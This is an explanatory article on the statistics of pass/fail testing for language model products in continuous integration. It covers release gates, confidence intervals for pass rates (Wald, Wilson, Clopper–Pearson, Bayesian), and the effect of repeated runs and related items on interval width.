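# Statistics for language model test scores: confidence intervals, sample size and pass/fail gates in continuous integration

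## Test suites, pass rates and release gates

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Companies build products on these models, such as assistants that answer customers, search tools, and agents that write code or take actions through other software. A product's behavior depends on the model, the prompt (the developers' standing instructions to the model), the tools the model can call, and the surrounding code. A developer who changes one of these parts usually cannot predict from the change alone how the answers will change. GitHub's *Measuring what matters*, which describes testing a server that lets models operate the company's code-hosting service, reports that tightening one tool's description or combining a few similar tools can shift results a lot.

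A test suite for a language model product is a set of items, each with an input and a rule for judging the output. For example, the input for one of GitHub's items is a question about how many issues users opened in a certain repository during April 2025. To pass, the model must call the tool that lists issues, with the right repository and starting date. The grader is whatever applies the rule, and it can be a program, a person or a second language model. GitHub uses a second model to check the more complex answers of Copilot, its coding assistant. A run is one execution of the product on one item. The observed pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of items.

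Practitioners mostly call these tests evaluations, or "evals", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for an item and "trial" for a run. Suites vary widely in size. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, while GitHub runs more than 4,000 tests on Copilot.

### From a change to a decision

Most software teams already practise continuous integration, in which a pipeline automatically runs tests whenever somebody changes the code. The same pipeline can run a language model test suite. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a fixed suite that runs whenever the team changes the model or its provider, the prompt templates, the ranking of retrieved documents, or large parts of the document collection. GitHub also reruns its tests daily against the models already in production and investigates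 when the results get worse.

Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* gives a small, complete example of a test suite for a coding agent. The suite runs every night and whenever a developer proposes a change to the agent's instruction files. For each item, the pipeline fetches the code as it stood before some past piece of work, copies in the instructions under test, has the agent redo the work, and runs the item's checks. In the example, a developer at an insurer shortens the instructions and deletes a line that forbids writing customers' data to the logs. The line looks redundant because other safeguards already catch data fields tagged "personal", but without it the agent logs a free-text field containing a customer's name and phone number. One check fails, the pipeline blocks the change, and the developer restores the line.

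A gate is a rule that releases, blocks or holds a change based on the test results. The example gate in Anthropic's guide blocks the change if any item fails, though the guide allows a lower threshold for a suite of 20 to 50 items.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release gate based on percentages. The product was a conversational assistant for marketing analysis, still in internal use, and its test suite grew from 59 to 133 scenarios over four weeks. The suite ran on every merge into the main code. The gate promoted a build if it reached fixed thresholds on five measures, including a task success rate of at least 80% and a safety pass rate of at least 95%. It rejected a build if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, and held anything in between for human review. Of 38 evaluation runs, 36 ended in promotion and two in rejection. Both rejected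 builds had a task success rate of 100% but failed on a separate measure, the share of answers with a proper citation, which was 50%.

### Why "everything must pass" does not carry over

A strict release gate, which requires every test to pass, suits ordinary software. The same input should give the same output, so a test can compare the output with the expected value, and a single failure shows that something has broken. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on regression testing, reports an argument by Ma and colleagues that a single failure no longer supports this conclusion in systems built on language models.

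Wording is part of the problem, because two replies can both tell a customer correctly how to return a parcel and have almost no phrases in common. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) therefore recommends that teams supplement or replace "expected equals actual" tests with graders that score meaning. Teams can also test actions. Google's *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide*, which sets the rules for tests of its Gemini command-line agent, tells contributors to check which tools the agent calls rather than what it writes.

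Better grading can handle differences in wording, but not a system that actually succeeds on one run and fails on the next. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to the "flaky" tests of conventional software, which pass and fail without any change to the program. Those tests are defects that should be fixed, but in a language model product the inconsistency comes from the product being tested.

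Much of the variation between runs is deliberate. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it normally draws the next token at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at temperature 0 the model always takes the likeliest token. Even then, its replies can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending an open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies. This happens because servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server, and it changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computer arithmetic rounds, a different order can give a very slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which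 token the model chooses.

Most such differences are harmless. The Feynman replies first differed in whether they gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" or "New York City", and any sensible grader would accept both. In long tasks, small differences can matter more. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. The agent planned to search for a certain piece of code in the first run and to check the source code in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed the task. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

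These accidents only partly cancel over all 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, surrounding software and temperature, running each ten times. The best and worst scores within a combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4% with nothing changed between runs.

Thinking Machines removed the part of this variation that comes from the servers by rewriting the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a separate speed test, the company's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that the standard software did in 26. A team that rents its model from a provider cannot make this change itself. Repeatability guarantees the same result from the same prompt, but a release decision compares two different prompts or models, and any edit can change the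 model's response to a borderline item.

If an assistant passes each item with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, and nobody has changed anything, at least one item will fail in about 18% of runs for a suite of 20 items, 39% for 50 items and 87% for 200. Larger suites therefore make the strict gate more likely to block a version that is as good as the last one.

Some failures are therefore normal, and how many depends on what the suite is for. Anthropic distinguishes suites that measure new abilities, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression suites, which check that the product can still do what it used to do and should stay close to 100%. Google has contributors label every test as one that always passes, usually passes or usually fails, and a new test should get the first label only after its nightly results justify it. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*,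 Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) advise against blocking changes on single noisy runs at all and prefer to watch pass rates over many runs. That advice is sound for a gate whose error rates are unknown. Whether it holds for a particular gate depends on how often that gate would be wrong, which can be estimated statistically.

### Chance in a score, and the words for it

If 90% of the beads in a very large jar are white, random draws of 20 beads, each returned before the next, will contain 18 white beads on average. But only 29% of draws will contain exactly 18. All 20 beads will be white in 12% of draws, and 16 or fewer will be white in 13%. The difference between the share of white beads in a draw and the share in the jar is called sampling error, though it isn't a mistake. It tends to be smaller in larger draws. The share of white beads is between 88% and 92% in about 71% of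 draws of 200, compared with 29% of draws of 20.

A test suite resembles a sample drawn from all the questions that customers might put to an assistant. The true pass rate is the share of those questions that the assistant handles acceptably or, more exactly, the long-run pass rate over a stated population of items and runs. Nobody can observe it directly. The observed pass rate is an estimate, and a confidence interval is a range that expresses how far off the estimate may be. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) calls the population a "question universe" and argues that evaluators should care more about the average over this universe than the average over the questions they happened to pick.

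The comparison with beads is imperfect in two ways. First, a bead has one colour, but an assistant may succeed on a given item nine times in ten, so chance enters through the runs as well as the choice of items. (The spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured comes from the runs alone, since they used the same 500 tasks each time.) Second, developers seldom choose items at random. They often use past failures, and the pass rate on those may differ from the pass rate on future customer requests.

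A regression is a fall in the true pass rate from one version to the next. A statistical test for regression starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption that is rejected only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. For a release, the null hypothesis is usually that the new version's true pass rate is at least as high as the old version's.

A gate can make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, in which the gate blocks a version that is good enough. The team loses time looking for a fault that does not exist, and after a few false alarms people tend to start overriding the gate.

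A missed regression occurs when a version that has become worse passes the gate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026. The company added an instruction to its coding agent's prompt to keep replies short, saw no regression in several weeks of internal testing, and shipped the change. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after its release. The internal tests may have missed the drop because they lacked the kind of item that the instruction harmed, rather than by chance.

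Power is the probability that a test detects a regression of a stated size. A suite that almost always detects a 20-point drop may rarely detect a two-point drop. For a given suite, a stricter gate misses fewer regressions but raises more false alarms. Adding items, or running each item more times, can reduce both kinds of error.

### The support assistant

Take a company whose assistant answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and cancellations. Its suite has 200 items. A developer rewrites the prompt, and the pipeline runs every item once with the old version and once with the new. The old version passes 180 items, or 90%. The new version passes 172, or 86%. Because both versions faced the same items, the team can also see how the results line up:

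| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 166 | 14 | 180 |
| **Old version fails** | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| **Total** | 172 | 28 | 200 |

The gate requires an observed pass rate of at least 85%, which on this suite means 170 passes. The new version passes 172 items, so the pipeline reports success.

The new version passes the gate, although its score is four points lower than the old version's. In the table, 20 items have changed their result, 14 for the worse and six for the better, and some of those might have changed if the pipeline had run the old version twice. How good is the new version over all the questions that customers might ask? Is it worse than the old one? If it is, could a suite of 200 items have been expected to reveal it? Should the change ship?

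## Confidence intervals for a single pass rate

The support assistant's new version passed 172 of its 200 items, an observed pass rate of 86%. To estimate its pass rate over all the questions customers might ask, the team needs an interval around that number. The usual calculations assume that the items are independent draws from the population of questions and that the pipeline runs each item once. Suites with related items or repeated runs need other formulas. Under these assumptions, the number of passes varies like the number of white beads in a draw from the jar. This pattern is called the binomial distribution, and its only unknown here is the true pass rate.

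Several methods can be used to compute a 95% confidence interval, but not all of them have 95% coverage. Coverage is the share of repetitions in which a method's interval contains the true value. A "95%" method with 88% coverage misses the true value 12% of the time, more than twice the expected 5%.

### The textbook interval

Let n be the number of items, r the observed pass rate and p the true one. Over many suites of the same size, r varies around p with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance) of √(p(1 − p)/n). By the Central Limit Theorem, the distribution of r gets closer to the bell-shaped normal curve as n grows, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. Nobody knows p, so the textbook method puts r in its place:

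r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

This is the Wald interval, also called the normal approximation. *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) traces it to Laplace in 1812.

For 172 of 200, the formula gives 0.812 to 0.908, which looks reasonable. For 18 of 20, it gives 0.77 to 1.03, but a pass rate can't exceed 1. The upper limit is above 1 for any score from 17 to 19 out of 20, or from 197 to 199 out of 200. For a perfect 20 of 20, r(1 − r) is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, as if 20 passes proved that the product never fails.

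Capping the upper limit at 1 does not help, because the error comes from using r in place of p. At high pass rates, a suite that scores too high by chance also gives too small an estimate of the spread. If the true pass rate is 90% and the suite has 20 items, a perfect score comes up 12% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. Together with the rare very low scores, these misses reduce the Wald interval's coverage to 87.6%.

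### Wilson's interval

Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*, kept the normal curve but calculated the standard deviation from each candidate for the true pass rate instead of from the observed rate. The interval contains every candidate for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the candidate. Statisticians call the check on each candidate a score test and say that Wilson's interval "inverts" it.

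If a model passes 18 of 20 tests, its observed pass rate is 0.90. A 95% interval includes the true rates for which 0.90 is within 1.96 standard deviations. For a true rate of 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.102 and 0.90 is 1.95 standard deviations away, so 0.70 is just inside the interval. A true rate of 0.65 is outside it, because 0.90 is 2.34 standard deviations away. The standard deviation is much smaller for true rates above 0.90. At 0.97 it is 0.038, which puts 0.90 at 1.84 standard deviations away, inside the limit, while at 0.98 the distance is 2.56, outside it. The interval therefore runs from about 0.70 to about 0.97. It extends further below 0.90 than above it, and it cannot go past 1.

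Algebra gives the exact limits. Write z for 1.96. The limits are the two values of p at which the distance is exactly z standard deviations:

(r − p)² = z² p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation in p:

(n + z²)p² − (2nr + z²)p + nr² = 0

Its two solutions are the Wilson limits:

[ r + z²/(2n) ± z√( r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 of 20, the equation is 23.84p² − 39.84p + 16.2 = 0, with solutions 0.699 and 0.972. For 20 of 20, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is n/(n + z²) = 20/23.84 = 0.84. For the support assistant's 172 of 200, the interval is 0.805 to 0.901.

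Agresti and Coull show that the midpoint of the Wilson interval is a weighted average of the observed rate r and one half, with weights n/(n + z²) and z²/(n + z²). Since z² is about 3.84, the midpoint is close to the pass rate you would get by adding four imaginary items to the suite, two that pass and two that fail. An observed rate of 0.90 on 20 items gives a midpoint of 0.836, while 0.86 on 200 items gives 0.853. The midpoint shifts toward one half because true rates nearer one half produce more spread in the scores, so they can be further from the observed rate and still be consistent with it.

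The new version's interval includes true rates as low as 81%, well below the gate's threshold of 85%, and also the 90% that the old version scored. The 172 passes cannot tell these possibilities apart. (Whether the new version is worse than the old one is a separate question, which needs an interval for the difference.)

### Exact, adjusted and Bayesian intervals

Wilson's method still relies on a normal approximation. In 1934, Clopper and Pearson avoided it by calculating the limits directly from binomial probabilities. Their lower limit is the true pass rate at which a score at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability. Their upper limit is the true pass rate at which a score at least as low has a 2.5% probability. For 18 passes out of 20, the limits are 0.683 and 0.988. Many textbooks call this the "exact" interval.

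Agresti and Coull looked for a method easier to teach than Wilson's formula. They add two passes and two failures to the results and then use the Wald formula, so 18 of 20 becomes 20 of 24. Wilson had already mentioned the estimate at the centre of this interval, (passes + 2)/(n + 4), in 1927.

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the team believes about the true rate before the test. A Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b, is a convenient prior for pass rates. After x passes and n − x failures, the updated distribution, or posterior, is also a Beta distribution, with parameters a + x and b + n − x, so the prior works like a count of earlier passes and failures. The middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval. Two priors are common. The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats all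 true rates as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, gives somewhat more weight to rates near 0 and 1.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) point out in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Bayesian Jeffreys interval always lies inside the exact Clopper–Pearson interval. The limits of both intervals are quantiles of Beta distributions. The lower Clopper–Pearson limit comes from a distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and the upper limit from one with parameters x + 1 and n − x. The Jeffreys posterior has parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½, which are halfway between those of the other two distributions.

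| 95% interval | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 172 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.769 to 1.031 | 1 to 1 | 0.812 to 0.908 |
| Wilson | 0.699 to 0.972 | 0.839 to 1 | 0.805 to 0.901 |
| Agresti–Coull (add two and two) | 0.684 to 0.982 | 0.806 to 1.027 | 0.804 to 0.902 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.683 to 0.988 | 0.832 to 1 | 0.804 to 0.905 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.696 to 0.970 | 0.839 to 0.999 | 0.805 to 0.901 |
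| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0.716 to 0.979 | 0.883 to 1 | 0.807 to 0.903 |

At 200 items, the five alternatives to Wald agree to within half a percentage point. At 20 items the choice matters more, especially for a perfect score, where their lower limits range from 0.81 to 0.88. The Agresti–Coull interval can still extend above 1, but cutting it off at 1 is safe here because the interval has a sensible width.

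### What each interval guarantees

Only the Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate and the size of the suite. Its coverage is usually higher than that, so the intervals are wider than they need to be. This happens because a suite of 20 items, for example, can produce only 21 different scores, so the probability in each tail can rarely be exactly 2.5%, and the method keeps it at or below that level. If the true rate is 90%, the coverage with 20 items is 98.9% for Clopper–Pearson and 95.7% for the Wilson, Agresti–Coull and both Beta intervals.

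The other methods promise something weaker. For any fixed true rate strictly between 0 and 1, even Wald coverage approaches 95% as the suite grows, but that says little about a suite of a given size. Agresti and Coull therefore calculated the coverage of 95% intervals at every true rate from 0 to 1 and took the average:

| Items | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
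| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

They argue that most people who use a 95% interval expect it to be right 95% of the time on average over many different problems, not in the worst case. If so, an approximate interval with coverage usually close to 95% is better than an "exact" one with coverage usually at 98%. This argument is good for a statistician who meets a new problem every day, but weaker for a team that runs one suite on one product, because the true pass rate then stays in a narrow range and deviations from 95% coverage don't average out.

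This is a serious problem for the Wald interval, because its coverage can change sharply when the true pass rate changes slightly. In an example from Brown and colleagues with 100 trials, the coverage is 95.2% if the true pass rate is 89.4%, but 91.1% if it is 89.3%. The drop comes from a single score, 94 passes, which occurs about 4% of the time. The Wald interval for that score begins at 89.35%, so it includes a true pass rate of 89.4% but excludes one of 89.3%.

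Adding test items does not reliably improve coverage. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues found that coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 trials, the interval for a suite with exactly one failure ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of suites have exactly one failure. A regression suite whose pass rate should stay near 100% has the same problem.

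Textbooks usually try to limit the problem with a rule of thumb, such as requiring at least five or ten expected passes and as many expected failures. Brown and colleagues show that such rules are not enough. Even with at least ten expected failures, the Wald interval's worst-case coverage in very large samples is 90.5%, compared with 93.8% for the Wilson interval.

Wilson's interval covers the true pass rate too rarely in two narrow regions near 0 and 1. With 100 items, its coverage drops to 83.8% at a true pass rate of 99.8%, according to Agresti and Coull. One failure in 100 gives an upper limit of 0.9982, and a product with a true pass rate slightly above that still fails at least one item in about 16% of suites. With 20 items, coverage is below 90% for only 1% of the possible true rates, but the true pass rate on a good regression suite may well fall in one of these regions. A team can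 correct for this by replacing the upper limit after a single failure with 1 − 0.051/n, as Agresti and Coull propose, or by using their adjusted interval, whose coverage never falls below 92% with more than ten items. Most gates don't need the correction, because they use the lower limit to check that a product is good enough, and the error is in the upper limit, which is too low and makes a very good product look slightly worse than it is.

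The intervals with better coverage than Wald's are mostly no wider. Agresti and Coull show that Wilson's interval is narrower than Wald's for any observed rate between 15% and 85%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, reach a similar result for expected widths. The Agresti–Coull interval is the widest of the alternatives, and the others are narrower than Wald's except near 0 and 1. For 172 passes out of 200, the Wilson and Wald intervals are both 9.6 points wide, and the Wilson interval is 0.7 points lower.

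*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion (2013)* reports that practitioners widely use exact intervals such as Clopper–Pearson, although methodologists often consider them too conservative. Brown and colleagues call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on coverage of at least the stated level. A team that has promised a regulator or a customer an error rate of no more than 5% has reason to insist, because Clopper–Pearson guarantees that limit and Wilson meets it only approximately.

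### Credible intervals and one-sided limits

A confidence interval and a credible interval can have the same limits and still mean different things. If the team repeated the test many times with new items, about 95% of the resulting 95% confidence intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 0.805 and 0.901. A 95% credible interval does give that probability, but only for someone who accepts the prior. Accepting the uniform prior means believing, before the test, that a pass rate of 5% is just as likely as one of 95%, which hardly anyone believes about a product already in use.

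A team could build a more realistic prior from the results of earlier versions, which would narrow the interval, but the benefit is doubtful for a regression test. Such a prior pulls the new version's estimate towards earlier scores, hiding part of the drop that the test is meant to find. The uniform and Jeffreys priors carry the weight of only two items and one item respectively. The main reason to use them here is that their intervals also behave well as confidence intervals.

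Intervals can also be one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. If a gate only checks whether the true rate is high enough, the team can put the whole 5% at the lower end and report only a lower limit. This means using 1.645 instead of 1.96 in Wilson's formula, which raises the lower limit for 172 passes out of 200 from 0.805 to 0.815. The team has to choose a one-sided or two-sided interval before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick whichever limit clears the gate.

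Methods that work well for two-sided intervals can be less accurate for one-sided limits. In a two-sided interval, too few misses at one end can offset too many at the other, which can't happen with a one-sided limit. Brown and colleagues warn that the binomial distribution's skew can cause larger errors in one-sided intervals. For a score of 20 out of 20, the one-sided 95% Wilson lower limit is 0.881. But a product with a true pass rate of 88% gets a perfect score in 7.8% of such suites, so the limit is too high more often than the intended 5%. The Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.861, and this method is the safer choice for a one-sided gate when a small suite has a high score.

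### Simulations of language model tests

Nothing in this theory is specific to language models, and most of it is more than 20 years old. People who test language models have nevertheless mostly used the Wald interval, when they have reported an interval at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t use the CLT in LLM evals*, set out to show how much this matters for small test suites. (The initials in the title stand for the Central Limit Theorem and large language models.)

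In a simulation, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 in total. They then computed intervals by five methods, at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

The Wilson intervals and the Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to their intended coverage at all four sizes. Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. In small suites, Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true pass rate much less often than intended. The bootstrap repeatedly samples the observed results with replacement, computes the pass rate of each new sample, and takes the middle 95% of those rates. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per data set, so the low coverage was not due to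 too few resamples. For pass/fail results, the bootstrap has the same flaw as the Wald interval, because it treats the observed rate as if it were the true one. For example, if all 20 items pass, every resample also has a pass rate of 100%.

The outcome at the 95% level was predictable because, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the simulation estimates the same averages that Agresti and Coull calculated in 1998. The uniform spread also favours the Bayesian method, which uses the same distribution as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by drawing the true rates from other distributions, including one concentrated around 83%. The Bayesian intervals then became too wide in small suites, but this problem faded quickly with more data. The researchers also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% and 95% in turn, with 3,000 data sets each, and saw much the same pattern.

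The paper uses a real test from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. Its 20 questions ask a model to type out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter of the alphabet. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for nine models of the GPT-4 and Llama 2 generation. Some of the Wald intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and others had zero width, neither of which can happen with Wilson's formula.

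Arawjo (2026) reached the same conclusion in a later and broader study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He simulated pass/fail scores with 12 true rates between 2% and 98%, which include the high rates typical of product suites. He also drew small samples from the real results of about 20 models on public benchmarks, and treated each full benchmark score as the true rate. He recorded average coverage, the worst coverage in any scenario, and a combined measure that penalises both wide intervals and intervals that miss the true rate.

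For a single pass rate, the Jeffreys and Wilson intervals had the best combined scores on the artificial data, and both had good coverage on artificial and real data. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for suites of 10 to 100 items. He prefers it to Jeffreys for consistency with the rest of his software package, evalstats, which mostly uses non-Bayesian methods, rather than for better performance. Across all the kinds of scores he studied, bootstrap intervals were overconfident nearly everywhere, and he strongly advises against them below 100 items.

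The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this cutoff as loosely informed by the simulations, and it applies to much more than single pass rates. Wilson's interval still works below the cutoff, with average coverage of 95.5% even at five items, but it is very wide. For five passes out of five, it runs from 0.57 to 1.

### The dispute over the normal approximation

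*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, gives the opposite advice. It recommends standard errors based on the Central Limit Theorem and an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which for pass/fail items is the Wald interval. Miller also sees no need for the bootstrap in ordinary cases, but for a different reason: the simple formula already works for any test with "a large number of questions".

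Miller does not say how large a test must be for the formula to work. Two of the three tests in his worked example have 2,500 and 5,000 questions, which is large enough. The third, a set of programming problems called HumanEval, has 164, and one of his fictional models scores about 84% on it. For 137 passes out of 164, the Wald interval runs from 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval from 77.1% to 88.4%. The two differ by 0.8 percentage points at each end, which would seldom change a conclusion about the model.

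The weighted average determines how fast the methods converge. For an observed rate of 90%, the midpoints of the two intervals differ by 6.4 points with 20 items, 2.9 with 50, 1.5 with 100, 0.8 with 200 and 0.3 with 500. Bowyer and colleagues set the threshold at "a few hundred" items, which seems about right for pass rates around 90%. It is too low for a suite that passes 99% or more of its items, because the number of failures is what matters there, and a suite of several hundred items may have only two or three.

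Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation is usually good enough when its assumptions hold. But they argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use, no worse in large suites and much better in small ones, so the Wald interval has no advantage. This argument is convincing for a single pass rate. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes both the Wilson and the Clopper–Pearson interval in one line of code.

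Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and the Agresti–Coull interval above that, because it is simpler and the three hardly differ at that size. In a published comment on the paper, Agresti and Coull preferred Wilson's interval for practical work and their own for teaching. A pipeline does not need a formula that is easy to remember, so it can use Wilson's interval for any number of trials.

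Miller's formula has the advantage of working for any score that is an average, including scores with partial credit, and it extends easily to related items and to differences between two versions. Wilson's formula covers only independent passes and failures.

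## Repeated runs, related items and what the interval refers to

Wilson's formula assumes that results are independent. Ten runs of one item are not independent, and neither are ten items written from one template, so the formula's interval has the wrong width for many suites. The size of the error depends on whether the interval refers to the items in the suite or to the questions that customers will ask.

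### The fixed suite and the wider population

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a system's performance on the fixed set of items in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those.

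Take a suite of 50 items that the pipeline runs ten times each. Forty items pass on every run and the other ten pass half the time, so the long-run pass rate on the suite is 90%. Suppose that 450 of the 500 runs pass. If the claim is about these 50 items, only the ten unreliable ones create any uncertainty, and a 95% interval runs from 88.0% to 92.0%. If the claim is about all customers' questions, the team might have picked 50 other items, with five or 15 unreliable ones among them. The interval then runs from 84.1% to 95.9%, three times as wide. (Both intervals use the normal approximation, which is good enough for an illustration.)

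NIST's *New Report*, which announces the publication, shows the same contrast for language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Intervals are wider for generalized accuracy, which refers to the broader population of questions, than for accuracy on the benchmark itself, and two models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on that population.

The population interval is needed for a claim such as "the assistant answers at least 85% of customers' questions acceptably", and the fixed-suite interval for one such as "the new version still handles the 50 cases that went wrong last year". Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts a fixed-suite interval only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions, and criticises a benchmark of command-line tasks for reporting only that interval. A regression suite of past failures is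 arguably another special case, since the team cares about those failures for their own sake. The population interval is also hard to interpret for such a suite, because nobody drew the items at random. In an engineering post of July 2026, the job-search company Indeed advises reading it as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the choice of items.

Neither interval predicts the score of the next run. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering design tasks, reports an interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for one agent's average score, based on three runs with the tasks held fixed, and warns that a new complete run could fall outside it. In the 50-item example, about 98% of single runs of the suite score between 84% and 96%, so a drop from 94% on Monday to 86% on Tuesday gives a developer no reason to look for a cause.

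When the pipeline runs each item only once, the ordinary interval for independent items refers to the population the items were drawn from. The support assistant's interval of 80.5% to 90.1% is therefore for its pass rate on customers' questions in general. An interval for its pass rate on the 200 test items alone would be narrower, but calculating it requires repeated runs, because one result does not show whether an item would pass again.

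### Variation between items and within items

Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation) into two parts. Each item has its own long-run pass rate, x. The between-item variance, B, measures how much x differs from item to item. The within-item variance, W, is the average of x(1 − x), and measures how much single results scatter around each item's own rate. For n independent items run K times each,

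variance of the score = (B + W/K) / n

Adding items reduces both parts of the variance, but adding runs reduces only the W part. For a fixed suite, B drops out because the items stay the same, and the variance is W/(nK).

Miller's example assumes that item pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between items (B) is then 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same item (W) is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Running each item twice cuts the variance by a third, four times by a half and six times by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, because extra runs don't reduce B. The interval's width is proportional to the square root of the variance, so two runs narrow it by 18% and four by 29%, with a limit of 42% as the number of runs grows.

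The formula shows why a team should not treat 50 items run ten times each as 500 independent results. Rerunning an item that always passes gives no new information about customers' other questions. In the example above, where B is 0.04 and W is 0.05, pooling all 500 runs gives an interval of 87.4% to 92.6%. That is too wide for the fixed suite and less than half as wide as it should be for the population.

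Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, five times under each of two prompts, and used the site's own judge to check whether each program passed. For a typical model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking were too close to separate.

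The mistake is easy to make. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which aims to improve the statistics of agent tests, recommends an interval that uses the pooled formula. Elsewhere it warns against pooling and gives the correct split of the variance.

The correct calculation for the population averages each item's runs and computes the standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the score) from the spread of those averages. For a fixed suite, the team estimates W from the disagreements among each item's runs. Wang shows that this works far better than comparing total scores from run to run. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from item-level results. A pipeline should therefore store the result of every run on every item as well as the nightly score.

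### How many runs per item

The value of extra runs depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), the share of the variance that comes from differences between items. If ρ is 1, every item either always passes or always fails, so repeating it adds no information. If ρ is 0, all items have the same pass rate, so running an item again is as informative as running a new one. Running each item K times instead of once multiplies the width of a population interval by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), which never falls below √ρ.

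| Test | ρ | Most that extra runs can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.59 to 0.95 | 2% to 23% |
| FRAMES, questions that need several documents (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.50 to 0.71 | 16% to 30% |
| GAIA, tasks for tool-using assistants (Mustahsan and colleagues) | 0.30 to 0.77 | 12% to 45% |
| Pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 1 (Miller) | 0.33 | 42% |

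These ranges mostly reflect how many items a system passes on some runs and fails on others. In the programming test, 20% of problems had such mixed results over five runs. Agents are less consistent. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 53% of its tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% had mixed results. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of a mid-range model on 32 coding scenarios, of which 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 had mixed results. That is half of the test, although the paper describes these scenarios as a small set.

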